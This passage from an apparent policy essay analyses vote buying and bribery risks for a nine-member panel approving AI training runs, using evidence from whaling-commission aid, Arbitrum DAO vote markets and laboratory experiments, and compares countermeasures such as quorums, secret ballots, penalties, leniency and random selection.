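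In the year after a country joined the pro-whaling side, Japanese aid was about 9 dollars per person higher than before. A year later it was 18 dollars higher, and it stayed there. For a country of 100,000 people, that is 1.8 million dollars a year. Japanese aid did not rise unusually before the switch, which suggests that Japan was rewarding the votes. The result depends heavily on a few small Caribbean island countries, including Dominica, Grenada, and Antigua and Barbuda.

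Aid from the three opponents fell by about 15 dollars per person in the year after a country joined Japan's side, as if they were countering Japan's offers with punishments. But the decline had started three or four years earlier. When Dippel allowed for that, the apparent punishment disappeared in the full sample, though it remained among countries that already belonged to the commission. Another possibility is that governments losing aid for other reasons became more willing to side with Japan. The evidence on Japan's own aid is therefore stronger. It is still a correlation, although the timing makes vote-buying the most natural explanation.

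Japan has always denied buying votes. One of its officials, quoted in Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), noted that India, which opposed whaling, received 187 times as much Japanese aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it. But India had roughly 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received about 50 times as much per head. That doesn't prove Japan bought its vote, because small countries often receive more aid per head. Another official told The Japan Times, in *The price of stalemate* (2007), that Japan gave aid to more than 160 countries, many of them opposed to whaling. Dippel's comparison is more informative than either side's totals because it follows the same country before and after it changed its vote.

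Some officials may also have received private benefits. Outside the Beltway's *Japan Accused Of Bribing Nations To Lift Ban On Whaling* quotes an undercover investigation by the *Sunday Times*, which found officials from six countries willing to consider selling their votes. Their willingness doesn't prove that they sold any. The newspaper also alleged that Japan had used cash and prostitutes as well as aid. If the allegations are true, Dippel's aid figures leave out part of what Japan paid.

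Sellers on the commission had two reasons to accept little for their votes. Lifting the ban needed a two-thirds majority, which Japan's side never came close to, so a single vote had almost no chance of changing the outcome. Many of the sellers also had no stake in whaling. Mali and Mongolia, for example, both joined Japan's side but have no coast. The aid data can't separate these two explanations, because both predict a low price.

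Japan proposed secret ballots at every annual meeting from 2001 to 2006, though secrecy would have made it harder for a buyer to check that sellers had delivered. Dippel suggests that secrecy might have made votes cheaper by protecting governments from voters at home, since a poll commissioned by the World Wildlife Fund found little public support for whaling in most of the countries that voted for it. In terms of the price formula, lowering the sellers' personal cost could have been worth more to the buyer than being able to check their votes.

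The whaling dispute is a poor guide to a panel with a fixed number of approvers, because a donor could recruit new voters instead of persuading existing members to change sides. Any country could join the International Whaling Commission for a modest fee, and its membership grew from 40 to 70 between 1991 and 2006.

### Ten thousand dollars for 19.3 million votes

Some organisations that run blockchain networks let the owners of a digital token vote, with one vote per token. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, is governed this way. Owners can keep their tokens but hand their votes to LobbyFi, a marketplace that sells the votes to the highest bidder or at a set price.

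In April 2025 a user called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ether, about 10,000 dollars, for 19.3 million votes in Arbitrum DAO. All of them went to one candidate in a committee election, according to Arbitrum's *DAO Discussion*. The committee was meant to oversee the organisation and keep it transparent, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The tokens behind the votes were worth about 6.5 million dollars, so the buyer paid roughly 0.15 per cent of their value. The buyer got more voting power than some of the organisation's best-known participants held.

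The offer, the payment and the votes were all public, so there is no doubt about the purchase in this case, but it is less clear what the money achieved. One delegate on Arbitrum's forum proposed a limit on bought votes and noted that the candidate would have reached the top five even with the limit in place.

An owner with 1,000 dollars' worth of tokens could have received at most about 1.54 dollars for their votes. If the wrong committee member would have reduced the tokens' value by 1 per cent, the owner stood to lose 10 dollars. Selling therefore made sense for any owner who thought their votes had less than a 15 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, and an owner with so few tokens would have put that chance close to zero. LobbyFi combined these small holdings into a block large enough to affect the result. Small miners are cheap to bribe because of the same voting externality.

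But the low price has a simpler explanation. Many token owners don't vote, so they give up nothing they would have used. Delegates on Arbitrum's forum described LobbyFi as the largest delegate in the organisation and saw low engagement as a deeper problem than vote buying. An earlier sale also suggests that the price had little to do with the owners' losses. Someone had bought about 20.1 million votes on another proposal for 0.0652 ether (around 130 dollars at the April exchange rate), which was about one-eightieth of the later price per vote. The owners are unlikely to have thought the later vote eighty times as important to them. Buyers probably wanted the committee seat more and were willing to bid for it.

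Token owners resemble Bitcoin miners more than they resemble approvers. There are many of them, most use pseudonyms, and a bad decision costs each one money in proportion to the tokens they own. They also sold their votes through an open market that treated the trade as normal, so selling itself probably did them negligible personal harm. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* also covers vote markets other than LobbyFi, including Event Horizon.

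A later purchase is more directly relevant to small panels. Blockful reports in *Governance Security* that it bought LobbyFi votes in an election for Arbitrum's Security Council, a small group that can act for the network in emergencies. A participant in the discussion put the price at 1.4 ether. Blockful called the purchase a stress test intended to make the organisation safer. Even if council members would refuse a bribe, a buyer could help choose them by buying votes from the much larger and less attentive group that elects them. A panel that approves AI training runs would face the same danger if a broad membership elected it.

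### When members buy from one another

Committee members can also buy votes from one another. In *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012) studied committees whose members can trade votes before they decide. In the equilibrium they describe, any trade leaves one member with enough votes to decide alone. Members are worse off overall than under ordinary majority voting if the committee is large enough, or if their stakes don't differ too sharply. They tested the theory in a laboratory market where participants could post and accept offers to buy and sell votes.

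Casella and Palfrey report on a related model that compares such a market with trades arranged by group leaders. The model predicts that the minority wins too often in the market and too rarely when leaders trade for their whole groups. Experiments strongly supported both predictions.

On the panel of nine, a government that wanted its own developer's run to go ahead could act as the member who buys control. It would already have one signature and need only four more. These experiments provide little evidence of what those four would cost, however, because ordinary vote markets include people who want the proposal to pass as well as people who want it to fail. On a panel where almost everyone expects to lose from the run, fewer members would find it worthwhile to buy control.

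### Cheap offers in the laboratory

Experiments can separate explanations that are hard to tell apart in real purchases, because researchers decide what each participant loses. The closest tests of a flat offer use exclusive contracts, in which a seller pays customers to shut out a rival. In *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009), one seller faced two customers. The rival could enter only if both customers refused to sign, which was the best outcome for both of them.

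When the seller had to offer both customers the same terms, letting the customers talk beforehand made the seller less successful and led the seller to offer more. The customers' agreements weren't binding, so talking helped them only by changing what each expected the other to do. Panel members might benefit in the same way from discussing an offer openly, if they were willing to admit that they had received one.

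When the two customers could talk, sellers who could offer them different amounts succeeded more often than sellers who had to treat both alike. Their usual response to communication was to divide and conquer, by making one customer an offer good enough to accept whatever the other did. One such offer is enough when the seller needs only one signature, but a buyer who needed five of nine approvers would have to pay more people this way.

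An earlier version of Landeo and Spier's paper also reports that secret offers made it harder for the seller to keep the rival out at a profit. This fits the theory of flat offers made all at once. In the same version, customers more often failed to hold out together when a person playing the seller chose the terms than when the researchers set them. Perhaps customers took a real seller's offer as a sign that the seller expected the other customer to accept.

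The follow-up *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) had four participants and included the rival as a person who could send messages but made no decisions. Messages from the rival helped the customers refuse together. This suggests that people who would suffer from a training run could make an approval panel's signatures harder to buy without matching the developer's money, if they knew about the offers in time and the panel was willing to listen.

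*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) compared sellers who approached customers in turn with sellers who made all their offers at once. According to the published version (2014), approaching customers in turn kept the rival out significantly more often. But it cost the seller a substantial amount, although in theory it should have been cheap.

The theory failed on price because customers became gradually more likely to accept as the payment rose, rather than switching from refusing to accepting as soon as an offer was slightly better than nothing. A model that allows for this fits their behaviour much better. A similar pattern on the panel of nine would make token bribes unreliable. If each approver independently had a 30 per cent chance of accepting a token sum, the buyer would collect at least five signatures only 10 per cent of the time. If an offer of 5 raised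 each approver's chance of accepting to 70 per cent, the buyer would succeed 90 per cent of the time and pay 31.5 on average. That is far more than the near-zero prices in the models of sequential and conditional offers, but still well below the quorum loss of 50.

Secrecy may also work differently when offers are made one after another. In *Naked Exclusion*, an earlier working paper from the same research, sellers who could pay customers different amounts did better than sellers who had to pay everyone the same only when they could make their offers both in sequence and in secret. Even then, their costs didn't fall significantly. So the experiments don't support a general rule that secret offers cost more, and the models don't predict one.

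Laboratory experiments have produced less evidence on bribery of actual committees. Fehrler and Schneider used simulated voters, and the participants who took money in exchange for harm to laboratory mice didn't risk prison or disgrace, whereas a bribed approver would.

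## Rules that raise the price of an approval

The designers of a panel can't change how much each approver would lose from a training run, but they can decide how votes are counted, who sees them and what happens to approvers who sell them. Their hardest problem is the conditional offer, which pays in full only if the approver's signature decides the outcome. Such offers can win a five-of-nine vote for almost nothing. Some rules raise the price of buying votes outright without making conditional offers more expensive.

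### How votes add up

These prices are for approvers who would each lose 10 if a harmful run went ahead, and 10 if the panel refused a safe one. For now, selling a vote has no personal cost.

| Rule | Permission, bought outright | Permission, conditional offer | Refusal, bought outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 50 | almost 0 | 50 |
| Seven of nine | 70 | almost 0 | 30 |
| All nine | 90 | 90 | 10 |
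| Five of nine, including two named approvers | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Five votes of nine, where one approver has four votes and five have one each | 20 | almost 0 | 20 |
| Two panels of nine, with five signatures needed on each | 100 | almost 0 | 50 |

Requiring unanimity raises the conditional offer to the full 90 because every signature is decisive. But a competitor could then stop a safe run for 10, and any approver could withhold a signature until somebody did them a favour.

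Dal Bó points out that a supermajority rule works against conditional offers if enough members never take bribes, though otherwise it seems to do little. If two of the nine are incorruptible, a briber facing a seven-of-nine rule needs all seven of the others, and the price rises from almost nothing to 70. Under an eight-of-nine rule, no sum would be enough. Under a five-of-nine rule, four members must be incorruptible before the conditional offer stops being cheap. If each approver has a 14 per cent chance of being incorruptible, as the experiment with laboratory mice suggests, a panel of nine will have at least two incorruptible members just over a third of the time and at least four less than 3 per cent of the time.

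Requiring the consent of particular approvers is a partial form of unanimity. Each named approver is decisive whenever enough of the others sign, so the buyer has to cover that approver's whole loss. If the nine approvers would lose 2, 4, 6, up to 18, naming the two who would lose the most, 16 and 18, would raise the price of a conditional offer to 34. Naming an approver adds nothing to the price if that approver wants the run to go ahead, as a developer's home government might.

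Giving one approver extra votes can make permission cheaper to buy. In the weighted example, the buyer needs to bribe only the approver with four votes and any one of the others, which costs 20. If the approver with four votes would lose 40 instead of 10, the price would go back up to 50. So weighted votes are safest when they are proportional to what each approver would lose.

No single quorum protects well against both bought permissions and bought refusals, but a panel can use different quorums for different decisions. Suppose seven of nine must sign to permit a run, while any three can pause one or tighten a limit. A developer would need seven approvers on its side either to get permission or to prevent a restriction, so the quorum loss is 70 in both cases. A competitor could buy a pause for 30. The panel could limit the damage by making each pause expire after a month unless five approvers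 renewed it.

Extensions of existing rules need a fallback in case the panel can't agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that AI chips could revert to a permanent baseline that always allows small computations, and might allow most uses other than AI research and development. With that baseline, refusing to extend the rules would no longer shut down the world's AI chips, so the panel could safely require more signatures for an extension. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology, and doubt that major states would accept being barred from frontier research indefinitely.

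Another proposed rule is a ratchet, under which the rules start strict and can only become more permissive. This would reassure chip owners that nobody could impose abusive rules on them later. It would also make a bought permission permanent, so any vote to loosen the rules would need a very high quorum.

### Secret ballots

A secret ballot stops a buyer from paying extra for a decisive vote, because the buyer can't see how each person voted. In Dal Bó's model, this raises the price of permission back to the quorum loss of 50. Secrecy does less against a buyer whom nobody would trust to keep a conditional promise. That buyer has to make a flat offer, and when everyone knows the losses, a flat offer that is sure to succeed already costs 50.

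Morgan and Várdy (2011), in *On the buyability of voting bodies*, find that a secret ballot is effective against vote buying when several buyers compete, but much less so when there is only one. The working-paper version treats secrecy as forcing buyers to pay for outcomes instead of votes. It also finds that voting bodies are most at risk when payments can depend on both individual votes and vote shares, both of which a conditional offer uses.

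Secrecy protects best when approvers dislike the act of signing itself. In the earlier example with a personal cost of 2, an approver who would sign for a flat bribe of just over 3.1 would want more than 28 if the bribe were paid only when the run was approved. *Corruption, Competition, and Contracts*, a paper published by the International Monetary Fund, makes the general point that votes cost more to buy when payment depends on something other than what the voters care about.

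On a panel of nine, the vote count alone can reveal how each member voted, as it does when the result is nine to nothing. A buyer could promise each approver 1 if all nine sign and nothing otherwise. An approver who expected the other eight to sign would then lose 1 by refusing, and the run would still go ahead.

A buyer can also reward groups. *Pivotal Patronage* (Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2009) studies a political party that promises a prize, such as a local public project, to whichever of three districts gives it the most votes. If everyone else votes for the party, a voter who joins them keeps their district in a three-way tie, with a one-in-three chance of the prize. Voting against the party would reduce that chance to zero. The voter therefore gains, on average, a third of the prize's value by supporting the party, even though the party is certain to win.

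One of their examples matches the panel, with nine voters in three groups of three and five votes needed to win. Voters lose 1 on average if the party wins, though individual preferences vary, and the prize is worth 1 to each member of the group that gets it. If every group has an equal chance of the prize, the party wins about 15 per cent of the time. If the prize goes to the most supportive group, there are equilibria in which the party wins about 35 per cent of the time, 81 per cent, or always.

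A developer could similarly promise a data centre to whichever bloc of states produced the most signatures. If each signer personally lost 2 by signing, a prize worth slightly more than 6 to each member of the winning bloc would keep all nine signing, provided they expected one another to sign. The developer would have to deliver only one data centre. As a remedy, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita propose mixing the ballots from all the districts before counting them. An approval panel could go further and announce only whether it gave permission.

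Some cryptographic schemes merge several approvals into one signature that doesn't show who contributed. But an approver might still be able to prove their vote to a buyer, unless the device that holds the signing key prevents it.

A secret vote doesn't hide who turned up. In *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot*, Morgan and Vardy (2012) show that a buyer under a secret ballot does best by paying lukewarm supporters to vote and lukewarm opponents to stay away. In their model, secrecy can increase the number of people who act against their own preferences. Paying opponents to stay away is a danger for any panel that decides by a majority of those present. With three supporters and six opponents, a buyer who paid four opponents to stay away would win by three votes to two. A fixed requirement of five signatures removes this option, because an absence then has the same effect as a refusal.

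The main drawback of secrecy is that the public can't tell which members approved a harmful run. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the people who hold members to account are both influential and well informed. He thought this could explain why, in 2004, the European Central Bank kept its votes secret and the Bank of England published them. Members of the European bank's board represent different countries, and pressure from home might distort their decisions. Approvers who represent states are in a similar position, but a run may also endanger their own citizens.

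Publishing the votes after a few years would be a compromise. The public could eventually judge the approvers, but a buyer who had promised to pay for decisive votes couldn't check them until they were published, so approvers would have to trust that the buyer would still pay.

### Penalties, deposits and disclosure

A buyer who makes a conditional offer has to cover the expected penalty of everyone who signs. Under a five-of-nine rule, a penalty of about 8.3 for each of the six signers brings the price back to the quorum loss of 50. The equivalent figures for other quorums are:

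| Signatures required | Signers needed so that nobody is pivotal | Penalty that brings the price to the quorum loss | Penalty that brings the price to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 8.3 | 15 |
| 7 | 8 | 8.8 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 9 | impossible | none | none |

The expected penalty is what matters, so the punishment has to be much larger if few sellers get caught. An expected penalty of 8.3 requires a punishment worth 83 to the approver if the chance of detection is 10 per cent, and 417 if it is 2 per cent. A penalty of 417 may be more than anyone can lose.

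Penalties too small to stop bribery altogether mostly make bribes bigger, according to the model in *Asymmetric Punishment as an Instrument of Corruption Control* (2014), a World Bank paper. Such penalties are still useful against a buyer with limited money, but approvers have to believe they will be enforced. In *Republic of Beliefs* (2021), Dasgupta and Radoniqi varied what participants in a bribery experiment believed about the law, and concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law isn't enough where people expect weak enforcement.

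Disclosure rules can raise the price of an approval without harsher sentences, by making bribes easier to detect. Approvers might have to publish their finances, their meetings with developers and any jobs they took afterwards. If this raised the chance of exposure from 2 to 10 per cent, and an exposed approver lost 90, the price of six signatures would rise from about 11 to 54. The buyer could respond by paying relatives, or by offering the approver's country an open deal that carries no personal penalty.

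A panel could also make approvers pay a deposit, which they would lose if they sold a signature. Ethereum can punish conflicting signatures because they are themselves proof of the offence, but no one can tell from a signature alone that it was bribed. The panel could instead keep the deposit of everyone who signed for a run that later caused serious harm. If a run had a 5 per cent chance of causing such harm, a deposit of 167 would add about 8.3 to the price of each signature. For a run with a 0.1 per cent chance, an honest approver would expect to lose only 0.17.

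The deposit would therefore discourage dangerous approvals much more than safe ones, without anyone having to prove a bribe. It would also punish honest mistakes, so cautious approvers might refuse worthwhile runs. It would do little to prevent the worst disasters, because approvers might not care about getting a deposit back after one.

Cooling-off periods raise the price of bribes that take the form of a future job. A panel might bar its members from working for developers for three years after they leave. Suppose an approver values income 10 per cent less for each year of waiting, and sees a 20 per cent chance that the developer won't keep its promise. To match a bribe of 10 today, the job would have to be worth about 17.1 when it starts. The rule also makes recruitment harder, since many of the people who understand training runs work for developers and expect to go back.

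### Leniency for whoever reports first

If the law punishes both the buyer and the bribed approver, both have reason to keep quiet. A leniency rule lets off whoever reports the bribe first, which gives each a reason to report before the other does.

The leniency rule works especially well against a buyer who pays for spare signatures. Suppose the punishment is equivalent to losing 90, and the rule means each bribed approver thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that any given one of the others will report. If six have sold, each faces a 23 per cent chance that at least one of the other five will report, which makes the expected penalty 20.4. The six signatures then cost about 122. Buying all nine would cost about 273, because each seller would have eight potential informers to worry about instead of five.

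The economist Kaushik Basu (2011) proposed a more lopsided rule in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe*. It would be legal to pay what he calls harassment bribes, which officials demand for something the payer is already entitled to, but still illegal to take them. If the law used to fine both sides equally, it would now fine the official double and return the bribe to the payer. The payer would then gain by reporting the bribe, which would deter the official from asking for it.

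An approval panel would face this problem if a member refused to sign for a safe run until the developer paid. The threat is particularly strong when approval must be unanimous. *Legalization of Bribe Giving when Bribe Type Is Endogenous* describes Basu's idea using project approvals and notes that it covers only projects that meet the legal requirements. Basu rejected full immunity for people who pay for something they don't deserve, though he was inclined to punish the official much more heavily than the payer. He also warned that officials might face blackmail and false accusations, and that payers who deal with the same officials repeatedly might not want a reputation for reporting them. A developer with many applications would be in that position.

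*Letting the briber go free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2014) tested the proposal on harassment bribes with students in Hyderabad, India, and found some support for it. According to ISBInsight, the research magazine of the Indian School of Business, when only officials faced punishment, the share of citizens who reported a demand rose from 25 to 59 per cent, and the share of officials who demanded bribes fell from 38 to 24 per cent. The effect was weaker when payers had little to gain from reporting, or when officials could retaliate.

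In the case that matters most for dangerous runs, both sides gain from the deal. *Corruption and Asymmetric Sanctions* (Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2023) models payers who buy illegal favours. A payer who reports gets the bribe back but loses the favour, so immunity for the payer alone leaves bribery as easy to sustain as under ordinary law. Immunity helps only if the state also pays the informer most of what the favour was worth.

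Getting a developer to report could take a reward close to the full value of a training run, whereas an approver who reports gives up only the bribe. If six approvers had each sold their approval for a little over 8.3, any of them would gain by reporting in return for immunity and a reward of 10. Leniency should therefore go mainly to approvers.

But leniency for both sides can backfire. In Perrotta Berlin and colleagues' model, an official who is treated leniently after being reported keeps the job and can punish the payer later. They built the model to explain a 1997 Chinese reform that legalised paying harassment bribes and offered lighter sentences to payers and officials who cooperated. Corruption convictions fell by about 30 per cent around the time of the reform.

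A fall in convictions could mean less bribery or less detection. In a random sample of court cases with 255 defendants, the average inflation-adjusted bribe rose from 486,000 to 1.3 million yuan after the reform, and the officials were more senior. This suggests that prosecutors had largely stopped pursuing small bribes. *Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption*, the published version by Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2026), also concludes that the reform may have reflected greater tolerance of small bribes. The Chinese figures therefore don't show that leniency deters bribery, but they don't rule it out either, because the reform didn't limit leniency to the first person to report.

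One-sided punishment may even help a buyer. An approver who is paid in advance can keep the money and refuse to sign, and the buyer can't go to court. But a buyer who is safe from prosecution can threaten to report the approver. Engel, Goerg and Yu (2016), in *Symmetric vs. Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Collusive Bribery*, suspected that this threat would let bribers enforce corrupt deals, and tested the idea by running the same experiment in Bonn and Shanghai. An earlier version, *Symmetric vs. Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Bribery*, reports that bribers were more likely to go to the authorities when the law treated them more mildly, but officials were less likely to grant the harmful favour when both sides faced equal punishment.

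For a panel that might approve a catastrophic run, preventing a bribed approval matters more than collecting reports of it afterwards. This is a reason to give buyers and approvers who stay silent the same punishment, with leniency only for the first to report. The panel would also have to remove any approver whom someone else exposed.

### Drawing lots, rotation and delay

Choosing approvers by lottery just before each vote makes bribery more expensive, because the buyer can't know in advance whom to pay. Suppose the lottery picks nine approvers from a pool of 200. A buyer who had already bribed 40 people in the pool would have a majority of the nine less than 2 per cent of the time. To have an even chance, the buyer would need to bribe 100 people, any of whom might report the bribe.

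The buyer's best response is to wait until the approvers are drawn and then bribe them. Courts choose jurors partly at random, and Jimmy Hoffa's middlemen still reached some of them. Random selection therefore protects the vote only if the gap between the draw and the vote is short, or if the names stay secret until the vote is over. A buyer could also try to influence who gets into the pool, or apply for approval repeatedly in the hope of a favorable draw.

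Major states are very unlikely to leave their own seats on a panel to chance. But each could draw lots among its own inspectors, for example to choose who signs for a particular training run. The drawback is that some runs would go to inspectors with less experience of the kind of system being trained.

Rotating approvers makes it harder for a developer to build a relationship with one of them over many applications. It also weakens any pact among approvers to refuse bribes, because such a pact relies on repeated dealings and those about to leave have little reason to keep it. Departing approvers may also be looking for their next job, so a cooling-off period is more necessary with rotation than with permanent membership.

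A delay before an approval takes effect gives investigators and rival bidders time to respond, if approvers can still withdraw their signatures or the panel can cancel the approval. Restrictions should take effect immediately, because a developer could otherwise finish a dangerous run before they applied.

Delays hurt honest developers too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to control AI chips, lists the delay signatures would add before a training run and the handling of unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems of multi-party approval. The review found no prototype of such a system.

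Review by a second body can double the price of an outright purchase, but it may not raise the price of a flat offer. Suppose a run needs five signatures from each of two panels of nine, and all eighteen approvers would lose 10 if it went ahead. If every vote count seems equally likely to them, each has a one-in-nine chance of casting the deciding vote on their own panel, and the other panel has an even chance of approving. Each approver therefore has a one-in-eighteen chance of deciding the outcome and will sign for about 0.56. Bribing all eighteen costs 10 in total, the same as bribing a single panel of nine.

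The second panel raises the price of a bribe more if its members also face penalties. With an expected penalty of 8.3 each, a conditional offer has to cover six signers on each panel, which raises its price from 50 to 100. A single reviewer with a veto in place of the second panel would decide the outcome whenever the first panel approved, and would want a bribe at least as large as their full loss.

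The reviewers should have to sign as well. If an approval stood unless they objected, a bribed reviewer would only have to stay silent, and a bribe for staying silent is much harder to prove than a bribe for signing.
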